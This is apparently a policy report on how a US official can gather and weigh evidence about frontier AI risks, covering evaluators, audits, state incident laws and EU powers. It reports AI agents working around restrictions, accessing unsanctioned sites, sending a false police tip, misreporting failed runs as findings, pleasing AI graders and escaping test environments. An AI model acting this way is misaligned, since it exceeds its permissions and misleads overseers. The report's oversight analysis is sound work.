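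Government testers can also cause incidents. AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations behaved in unsanctioned ways and accessed the code-sharing platform GitHub. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the developer's filters, which it described as common practice. It has since changed its security arrangements. A government tester has no product to sell and can build wide experience. AISI, for example, studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. But a government tester's budget and standing may grow if AI looks dangerous, and it needs developers' cooperation to test unreleased models.

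### Explaining disagreements between evaluators

Developers often argue against delay on the grounds that their models do valuable work. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, it said the model scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks, at about 5 percent of the cost. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published the same day by the research group Epoch AI, Hong (2026) graded models by hand on tasks from Epoch's own work. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Neither model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

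One possible explanation is that OpenAI's comparison was uneven. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model was used. If Fable averaged 50 percent on the 113, perfect scores on the other nine would raise its average by 3.7 points, less than the 5.5-point gap, so the missing tasks probably don't explain Astra's lead. The cost comparison is less reliable, because OpenAI ran Fable at its maximum setting and Astra at one called "xhigh".

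Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) note in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Epoch's tasks include planning research and designing graphics, which require a model to judge what matters. In one pilot experiment, the earlier model GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. An automatic grader that checked only whether the report was complete might have missed the mistake.

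Epoch's result has limits too. Its tasks come from a single organization, whose staff may be reluctant to find that a machine can do their jobs. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task once a model could do it acceptably, so its average tends to understate what models can do across all the work Epoch once tested. Another outside benchmark gives results closer to OpenAI's. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but consider it bad at software engineering.

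A regulator that set a threshold using Epoch's benchmark index would treat the two models as equal, while one that used the hand-graded tasks would not. Neither score is a good substitute for a test that involves trying to break into a network. The regulator should use the measure closest to the harm the rule is meant to prevent, even if another measure is more precise.

Some disputes arise because the sources are discussing different models. METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not cross one of its thresholds for autonomy. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the newsletter writer thezvi considers these two positions irreconcilable. But METR's estimate concerned a newer internal model, which thezvi judges to be close to Mythos 5.2 in ability.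 Before deciding who is right, an official should ask METR and Anthropic to apply the same definition to the same model.

### Rivals, customers and incident records

A rival has the skill to find a developer's mistakes and a reason to publish them, but it also chooses what to compare. Officials can use OpenAI's results against Fable mainly as a list of tests for someone else to repeat. They can rely more on a rival's specific criticism, such as a bug that anyone can reproduce, than on its overall ranking.

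Customers know whether a model helps them, so they can check a developer's claims about the harm from delay. If Developer A says hospitals need its model three weeks earlier, the official can ask hospitals what they would do with those three weeks. Public complaints are weaker evidence. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi reports that most feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative and that the model seems good at pleasing AI graders. That fits Epoch's findings, but people who post about a model are not a random sample of its users.

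Incident records kept by outsiders reveal harms that a developer missed or did not mention, but the number of entries is a poor measure of how many harms occur. The OECD's database lists the reorganization of OpenAI's Preparedness team as an incident or hazard, though a reorganization is not itself a harm. Press attention also affects what these databases contain.

An official can still use outside records to estimate how many incidents are missing from a developer's own log, with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose A's log shows 20 cases in which an agent broke out of its test environment, victims and platforms recorded 15, and five cases appear on both lists. A's log includes five of the 15 cases outsiders recorded, or one third. If it includes the same share of all cases, the true total is about 60.

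This works only if the lists are independent. If victims learned from A about some of the breakouts, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. If victims mainly notice the kinds of breakout that A's monitoring misses, the estimate will be too high. Even a rough estimate is better than treating A's 20 as the total.

### Staff testimony and the OpenAI dismissals

Current and former employees can tell an official which tests a developer ran, who objected to a release and where to find the records. But they may own shares in the company, bear a grudge against it or know only their own team's work, so the official should ask for details that someone else can confirm, such as the date of a test or the name of a log. Whistleblower protection can make staff more willing to provide these details.

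A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard such testimony can be to assess. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, which investigated the Hugging Face breach and published a detailed report in August.

*OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes posts by Korbak, one of the three, who wrote that OpenAI had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Korbak believes the real reason for the firing was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni, another of the three, reported being criticized for speaking too much to outside safety organizations, took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, and denied it. In a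 letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said they feared the handling of their dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

OpenAI gives a different account. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. OpenAI denied that the decisions were related to raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It also said it was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors. It did not publish the details of the alleged breach.

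The researchers' careers and OpenAI's reputation depend partly on whom people believe. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi writes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. But those outsiders were mostly reading the same public statements, so their agreement adds little evidence. METR would know what the researchers told it, and OpenAI has its policies and the findings of its investigation. Comparing those records could settle more than further statements would.

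The Commerce official can write a rule without deciding who is right, but must consider how the dismissals affect other employees. Suppose the official thinks there is a 0.30 probability that a developer is hiding a serious fault. If there is a 0.60 probability that someone on its staff would reveal such a fault, and nobody would invent one, silence from staff lowers the official's estimate to 0.15. If fear of dismissal reduces the probability of disclosure to 0.20, silence lowers the estimate only to 0.26. Staff may become more cautious even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because they cannot see the evidence for it.

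### How much an audit can detect

An outside audit can combine model tests with documents and staff interviews. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The costs below are rough estimates, and the dates are forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Could miss | Cost | Feasible |
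|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system and a few internal papers | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Deliberate concealment; abilities that are hard to draw out | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months; some model internals, test logs and staff interviews | Selected results; gaps between policy and practice | Undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
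| AAL-3 | Years; all models, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

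The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An AAL-1 auditor largely trusts the company's statements, and so might accept Developer A's ten clean results without learning that A had tested forty models. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of A's tests and examine samples of its logs, and so would be much more likely to discover that A had selected which results to report. The official should therefore ask which level an audit reached before treating it as a check on A's claim.

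An accurate audit of one model can also give a wrong picture of the whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this an abstraction error and gives the example of a company with a well-controlled public product and a riskier internal tool that has broader permissions. An audit limited to OpenAI's public products would not have covered the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face breach. Later changes to a product's tools or filters can make a correct audit out of date.

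Staff of evaluation organizations and an AI insurer helped write the paper, and their employers could gain business if governments required audits. The paper's warnings about what audits miss go against that interest, so they are more credible than its case for more audits.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Developers usually arrange outside evaluations through individually negotiated contracts and can influence their timing, scope and publication. Some don't disclose who the evaluator was. Even an auditor whose fee does not depend on the result may expect a favourable report to bring more work or continued access. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends disclosing financial ties, barring lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, and imposing waiting periods on people who move between auditor and company. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should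 draw an unfavourable conclusion.

Other professions consider an auditor's independence at risk if one client provides more than about 10 or 15 percent of the auditor's fees. This threshold would be difficult to apply to frontier AI because there are so few developers. An auditor with six equal clients would get almost 17 percent of its fees from each, so it would need a seventh client or other work to stay below 15 percent. At AAL-3, the paper requires someone other than the audited company to pay. A regulator could charge every covered developer a fee and assign the auditors itself. The auditors would still need the developer's cooperation, but they would not need to please it to be hired again.

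Several legislatures are considering a system of licensed private verifiers. The government would set safety outcomes and license organizations that compete to certify developers against them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticizes this system, but first gives the argument for it, which is that private verifiers understand the technology better than legislators or agencies do, and that competition gives them a reason to keep their standards current. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require the largest developers to hire such verifiers. Connecticut has already created a pilot program with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court but not fully protect them from liability.

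The institute objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, which gives a verifier a financial reason to be lenient. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, under which insurers would lose money if they underestimated the risk. An insurer might charge $2 million a year for cover that pays $100 million if a developer's agent causes a disaster. Ignoring its other costs, it would break even if the annual chance of a disaster were 2 percent. If the true chance were 5 percent, it would lose an average of $3 million a year. A verifier that underestimated the risk in the same way would keep its fee, although it might lose its reputation or licence.

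Insurance also has weaknesses. Insurers compete for customers too, and one that has received no claims may charge too little for years before a disaster exposes the mistake. An insurer also has no financial reason to measure losses above the limit of its cover, or harms for which courts would not hold the developer liable. Some insurers have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies, which suggests compulsory cover could be hard to obtain.

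Insurance is the better check on risks that produce regular claims of a size insurers can pay. For rare catastrophes, direct testing is more informative, and licensed verifiers could do it well if the regulator assigned and paid them. An insurer could also hire a verifier before setting its price.

The Commerce official could use insurance as evidence without making it compulsory. The official could ask several insurers what they would charge to cover damage from intrusions by a developer's agents, first if the developer runs the network test and then if it doesn't. A much lower price for developers that run the test would be evidence that it reduces risk, provided the insurers had examined the test themselves and were committed to honouring their quotes.

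## Getting evidence that only the firms hold

Outsiders can test a released model, but they can't tell the Commerce official how many models Developer A tested, or how long A took to notice that an agent had escaped. The official has to get those facts from A. It makes sense to start with the method that burdens A least and use stronger ones only for questions that remain unanswered, partly because a court may ask why a less burdensome method wouldn't have been enough.

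### Questions in a fixed form

The least demanding method is a questionnaire with a required format. The official asks A for its results on the network test, not its opinion of the test. Each model gets one row, with the date, the number of runs, the number in which the model gained administrator control, the staff hours and the computing bill. A named executive signs the table, since a knowingly false statement to a US agency is a crime. In any cell without a figure, A must write "never tested", "not recorded" or "withheld", because a blank could mean any of the three and only "withheld" suggests that A has something to hide.

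Firm A could still leave out runs that it abandoned when they began to look bad, but the omission tends to show up as a mismatch between columns. If A reports 12 runs but its computing bill would cover 60, it has to explain the other 48.

A US agency generally needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget before it puts the same questions to ten or more companies, so it could question nine developers sooner than ten.

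### Published frameworks

California, New York and Illinois now require developers to publish some of what they know. All three laws apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they place heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The developer must explain in the framework how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it handles models that only its own staff use. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a model. The official could compare these documents to learn which developers already treat network intrusion as a danger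 threshold, and what they do when a model crosses it.

A developer can be fined for breaking its framework but not for writing a weak one, so a cautious lawyer will promise little. Signs of a weak framework are thresholds without numbers and commitments to "consider" things. New York's law requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California's omits the words "in detail". A developer can also loosen its framework when a model is about to cross a threshold. It has to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, so the official can compare revision dates with release dates.

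Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The objection is fair, so officials should treat a developer's framework as a promise and look elsewhere for evidence that the developer is keeping it.

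### Incident reports and their deadlines

The three states also require developers to report "critical safety incidents". The table compares SB 53 with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
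| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining that it occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that it occurred |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
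| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule that the state agrees to | Every three months, or on another schedule that the state agrees to |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
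| First public summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. All three laws cover harm from a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. They cover theft or loss of control of a model if it results in death or injury. They also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe. An agent that caused $900 million of damage without hurting anyone would fall outside the definition unless it had also deceived its developer in this way. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face is hard to fit into the definition for the same reason. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments to SB 53 limited some categories to events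 that cause actual harm and lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million.

A developer can delay a report by being slow to decide that it has discovered anything. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report after they "discover" an incident but does not define the word. New York and Illinois partly fix this by counting from when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. In any state, a long interval between the first internal alert and the report is a bad sign, and regulators can find it only in the developer's own logs. California and New York require every frontier developer to report incidents, but only large developers face civil penalties for failing to do so.

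Staff are the main check on incidents that a developer never reports. Under SB 53's whistleblower rules, once an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. But the rules protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this restriction to late amendments. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53's rules cover disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues, but don't mention outside evaluators such as METR. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

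The Commerce official may be able to see some of these reports. The reports are exempt from public records laws, but California can share them with the federal government and New York with other government bodies.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's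 *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

None of the three state laws would have required Anthropic to report the tip, because it hurt nobody and was far from catastrophic. Even if the laws defined reportable incidents more broadly, a deadline would have shortened only the part of the delay after Anthropic noticed the tip. Suppose that 50 of the 60 days passed before anyone there noticed it. California's 15-day limit would have changed nothing, and a 72-hour limit would have shortened the delay by a week. If Anthropic had instead noticed after ten days and waited another 50 to report it, the 72-hour limit would have cut the delay by 47 days.

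A rule should require three dates for each incident: when the action happened, when a person or monitoring program first noticed it, and when the developer reported it. The delay between the action and its discovery measures how good the developer's monitoring is, and so how far regulators can trust an empty incident log.

The police would have gained little from hearing sooner, but earlier detection could have helped the industry more. Anthropic might have cut off internet access weeks earlier, and a prompt report could have led other developers to search their own logs for similar behaviour. Small incidents like this are also common enough to learn from, whereas a disaster will become public whatever the reporting rules are. Prompt reports of harmless escapes are probably more useful for writing rules than the reports of catastrophes that current laws require.

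The drawback of counting every blocked request as an incident is that a state office could receive more reports than it can review, and a developer could hide a serious incident among hundreds of trivial ones. The regulator could ask for a full report within 72 hours whenever a model accesses a system outside the company without permission, and a monthly table of all smaller incidents.

### Orders to hand over information

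A regulator that can order companies to provide information can choose the questions and penalize a company that doesn't answer. The EU has had the power to enforce such orders against makers of general-purpose AI models since August 2026. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission may request the documentation that the law makes developers keep, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission's AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and the deadline.

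Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a company risks a fine if it ignores a request or gives an incomplete or misleading answer. The AI Act caps these fines at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, far more than the American states' penalties.

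Article 91 is mainly a tool for checking compliance, so it is imperfectly suited to designing rules. The Commission could ask how a developer tested a model under the existing law, but would struggle to justify asking about the cost of a test that no law requires.

The United States has no equivalent law for AI, but the FTC has used its older power to investigate unfair and deceptive business practices. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed the subpoenas in mid-October, as part of an investigation that began over the summer. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding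 AI safety probe* reports that Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

Those documents may be just what the Commerce official wants, but the FTC is collecting them to decide whether particular companies broke the law. Companies answer such demands through lawyers, as narrowly as they safely can, and the FTC may not be free to share what it receives.

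Companies can also comply with an order by sending 200,000 pages, which may hide the dozen that matter. The official can ask for an index first and choose documents from it. This also exposes gaps, such as three missing weeks in a weekly safety report, or a memo that is cited in other documents but that the developer never handed over.

### A court asks what the information is for

Any American agency that wants to demand information from a whole industry should study what happened to the FTC's merger form, which companies must use to notify the government of a planned large merger. In October 2024 the FTC's commissioners, from both parties, voted unanimously to expand the form. Steptoe's *Update On New HSR Rule* (2025) lists some of the additions, including the reasons for the deal, a list of top customers and more ordinary-course documents. The agency had previously requested such material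 only when a deal looked worrying.

On 12 February 2026 a federal judge in Texas struck down the new form at the request of the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups. Milbank's *HSR "Re-Form"* (2026) reports that the judge found the agency's reasoning "arbitrary and capricious" and held that the form exceeded the FTC's authority, which extends only to information "necessary and appropriate" for judging mergers. The judge called the benefits "illusory" or unsubstantiated, according to Mondaq. The FTC had not shown that the new form would prevent a single illegal merger that the old one would not have. It had claimed that the form would save its staff time, but gave no specifics. Every merging company had to bear the cost, although few mergers raise concerns.

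The FTC appealed, and an appeals court briefly kept the new form in force. The court ended that stay on 19 March and the old form returned, as National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Lifts Stay on Court Order Vacating New HSR Form* (2026) reports. The FTC can still ask for the same information deal by deal. According to Mondaq, it was unclear whether the agency would continue its appeal. Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur* reports that the administration has since asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges may strike down an agency's rule for everyone, as the Texas judge did. Even if the administration wins, an agency will still have to show the benefits of the information it demands.

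An AI regulator often can't prove that information is useful before it has seen any, so it should start small. It could question three developers and record every point on which their answers changed the draft rule. Suppose a full questionnaire would cost ten developers $200,000 each, or $2 million in all. If it had a 5 percent chance of stopping the agency from imposing a test that wasted $100 million, it would be worth $5 million on average. A judge would want evidence for the 5 percent estimate, and the small trial would provide some of it. Congress could reduce the problem further by naming the information in the statute, as the American AI Security Act does with training, safety tests and deployment plans.

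### Auditors and inspectors

An auditor can examine the evidence behind a company's summaries. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois is the first state to require such audits, under a law that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. From 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and give it all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may forbid notes and copies. The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has deviated and how good its internal controls are.

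California and New York both considered requiring audits but dropped the idea. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to give the young auditing profession time to grow. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's bill also originally included an audit requirement.

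For a rule-writer, the Illinois audit has two weaknesses. It checks only whether the developer did what the law and its own framework require, so a developer with an undemanding framework will pass easily. The state also receives the report only after the developer has redacted it. If a company has a clean audit, a vague framework and several incidents, the framework is probably the problem. The rule-writer would also have reason to question heavy redactions in the part about deviations, or a change of auditor straight after a critical report.

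Inspectors with direct access are the strongest tool. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself to check compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate risks on a European scale. The second purpose is broader and therefore more useful for designing rules. The European Commission's *Article 92* explains that the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through technical interfaces or to source code. Anthropic has volunteered for something similar. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators embedded in it, according to AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, a critical commentary.

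Inspectors working inside a company can learn things that no document records, such as how often engineers restart a test because they dislike how it is going. The developer can steer inspectors towards its most careful team, but they can use computing records to check for this. If the projects they have seen account for only 60 percent of the computing power in use, they should ask about the rest. Inspectors who spend months with the same engineers may also come to share their outlook, so the regulator should rotate its inspectors.

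### What California's first year has shown

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, but California has not yet published its first summary of incidents, so more is known about the law's design than its results. In February 2026, Mondaq noted that the state had not released its official reporting system and was giving developers contact details instead.

The fullest study of California's SB 53 is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. It describes the law, which follows the "trust but verify" principle, as a way to generate evidence for later policy. The report finds that early decisions on which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports will shape the system for years. It also concludes that California needs a stronger evaluation system and must make sure the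 government gets enough information on serious incidents.

The report's list of contributors is a good example of how to record people's interests. Starred notes show where contributors went after they had done the work. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the 2025 study that inspired SB 53, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen works for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Two other writers are at Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety work. Anthropic and OpenAI have to obey the law, and the emergency office might gain staff and money if the law is expanded. An official could note these interests without assuming that they altered the text, and could ask whether anyone was discussing a new job while still writing.

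On 18 November California's governor, Gavin Newsom, similarly proposed independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, and wider incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). In September he had signed two laws creating a system of independent verifiers and a register of AI auditors.

Others want the law to stay narrow. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. That approach works only if the state learns about demonstrated risks. The current definition of an incident excludes most of them, including the events of this summer and autumn, so even someone who shares the foundation's preference for light regulation has reason to want broader reporting.

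### What firms object to

Developers' most common objection concerns trade secrets. State laws let them redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but they must describe what they removed, explain why, and keep the full text for five years. Companies may still be tempted to redact whatever embarrasses them. A regulator with the power to request the full text could check ten redactions chosen at random. If a fifth of all redactions were unjustified, the sample would have about an 89 percent chance of including at least one of them.

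Security is a more serious concern. A good incident report explains how an agent escaped, which could help someone who wants to help another agent escape, and an office that held such reports from every developer would be an obvious target for hackers. California restricts reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. The regulator should read the most sensitive details at the company and take away only its own conclusions, even though other experts then can't check its work.

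The burden grows when several governments ask for the same facts in different forms. All three states let a developer satisfy their incident-reporting rules by meeting an equivalent federal standard, if the state has approved one. AI Central argues that audits and embedded evaluators favour large companies, which can afford the lawyers. Illinois requires audits only of developers with revenue above $500 million, which answers most of this objection to its law.

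A company may also fear that its answers will incriminate it. American courts have long held that a corporation has no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, although its executives do when they testify about themselves. In the EU, companies must hand over facts and documents but need not admit that they broke the law. Even so, a developer that expects a fine for each honest report will report less. A regulator could promise not to base a penalty on a prompt and complete report. The promise should cover only the report itself, or developers could escape punishment for misconduct by confessing to it.

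### When a refusal counts against the firm

Suppose the official assigns a 0.30 probability to Developer A's latest model having broken into the simulated network, and asks for the test logs. A refuses, citing trade secrets. If A would refuse with probability 0.8 when the logs show a break-in and 0.5 when they don't, the likelihood ratio is 1.6 and the official's probability rises only to 0.41.

Now suppose the official offers to send one reviewer with a security clearance, who will read the logs at A's office and take no copies. A developer with good logs now has little reason to refuse. If it would refuse with probability 0.1, and a developer with bad logs would refuse with probability 0.6, then a refusal is six times as likely when the logs are bad, and it raises the official's belief that A's logs are bad to 0.72. Protecting confidentiality thus reassures honest companies and also makes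 a refusal much more informative.

An official can reasonably draw an adverse inference from a developer's refusal to share records if the official knows that the records exist, has asked for something specific and has offered protection that addresses the developer's stated reason for refusing. The inference is stronger if other developers have accepted the same terms. If every developer refuses, the terms may be bad, or the companies' lawyers may all have given the same advice.

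A regulator should draw an inference from A's refusal only about the question A declined to answer. A's refusal to show one model's logs is weak evidence about its costs, and weaker evidence about other developers' models.

The official can often avoid arguing over motives by announcing in advance what the agency will assume if a developer doesn't answer. The agency might use its own estimate of $2 million for the network test unless a developer's records support a higher figure. With authority from Congress, it could also presume that a developer is above the threshold if it won't reveal its training compute. That would remove the circularity in establishing which developers a rule covers. The agency should send developers the assumption in writing, give them time to reply, and publish its reasons. A court is more likely to accept an assumption that a developer could have corrected by providing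 its records.

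## Deciding when the evidence stays thin

Even with Developer A's logs, the Commerce official may not know how likely an AI agent is to cause a disastrous intrusion next year. Tests can show that a model is able to break into a network, but nobody has seen enough disasters to estimate how often they will happen. The official still has to decide whether to require the network test. AI researchers disagree about how much evidence a regulator should have before acting.

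### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In a 2024 essay, Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued that the risks used to justify "highly committal" AI policy should meet a high evidentiary standard. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard can make the evidence harder to get. Both groups consider evidence indispensable and think there is too little of it.

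They also largely agree on what counts as evidence. In their report for California, Bommasani and colleagues include simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries, and point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict the harm. So the absence of an AI catastrophe to date is a poor argument for waiting. In *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, compares AI to Mount St. Helens, which geologists expected to erupt even though it had been quiet for more than a century. The comparison is a little generous to AI forecasters, since the geologists could study the volcano's earlier eruptions.

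Casper and colleagues' next premise is that the existing evidence is biased, partly because companies control it. Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and a good record can mislead them. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded. If a regulator demands proof of harm, a developer can block a rule by withholding its records. The premise holds for internal test results, but less so for the public record, where Tran and colleagues found that businesses cited fewer sources than most other organizations did.

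Casper and colleagues add that five of the essay's 17 authors had industry ties that it did not list. One was Meta's vice president for AI research. A note added in October 2024 acknowledged unlisted affiliations without naming them. The official should record those stakes, but they don't prove the essay wrong. Casper has a smaller stake because he has written about AI audits, a field that would grow if the law required more documentation.

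The most useful part of the reply distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process requirements, which govern how they go about it, for example by making them test, record or report. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a nutrition label is a process requirement. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that for a process requirement it is a reason to adopt one, because the requirement produces the missing information. They list 15 such measures, including registering models and reporting incidents. In February 2025 they counted nine of these fully in place in the EU and one in the United States, where state disclosure laws have since added several.

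Bommasani and colleagues also recommend policies that generate evidence, so the remaining disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. It is about whether process requirements are cheap enough to impose when evidence is thin. Casper and colleagues call the downside of making developers register large models "practically negligible", which seems right for a registration form. The network test is also a process requirement, but it may cost $2 million or more per model, and it would become a substantive rule if failing it blocked a release. EU regulators must keep every measure proportionate to its aim, as *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) explains, and EU law makes no exception for tests. The official must therefore compare the network test's costs with its benefits, even if it is called a process requirement.

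Some companies may object that information collected now will be used to justify heavier rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that if this happens, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers. That is a good answer to this objection, but it does not help a company that fears leaks or lawsuits.

### The case for waiting

A rule based on a guess can stay in force after the guess is out of date. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model may pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the figure dated from 2023 and that tens of models would soon exceed it. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

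*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, argues that compute thresholds work best when they pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. It cites aggressive projections in which hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ operations by 2026. A threshold that low could burden research institutions and smaller developers, discourage promising techniques that need a lot of computing power, and cover more models than the regulator has the staff to assess.

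The EU also set dates for its rules on high-risk AI before it had the means to apply them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, so the EU postponed the rules to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Companies that prepared early had already spent money to meet the original dates. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU only gained time.

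Regulators may also have time to learn. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that organizations adopt AI slowly where safety is critical. This is reassuring about hospitals but less so about hacking, because hackers can adopt a new model without anyone's approval.

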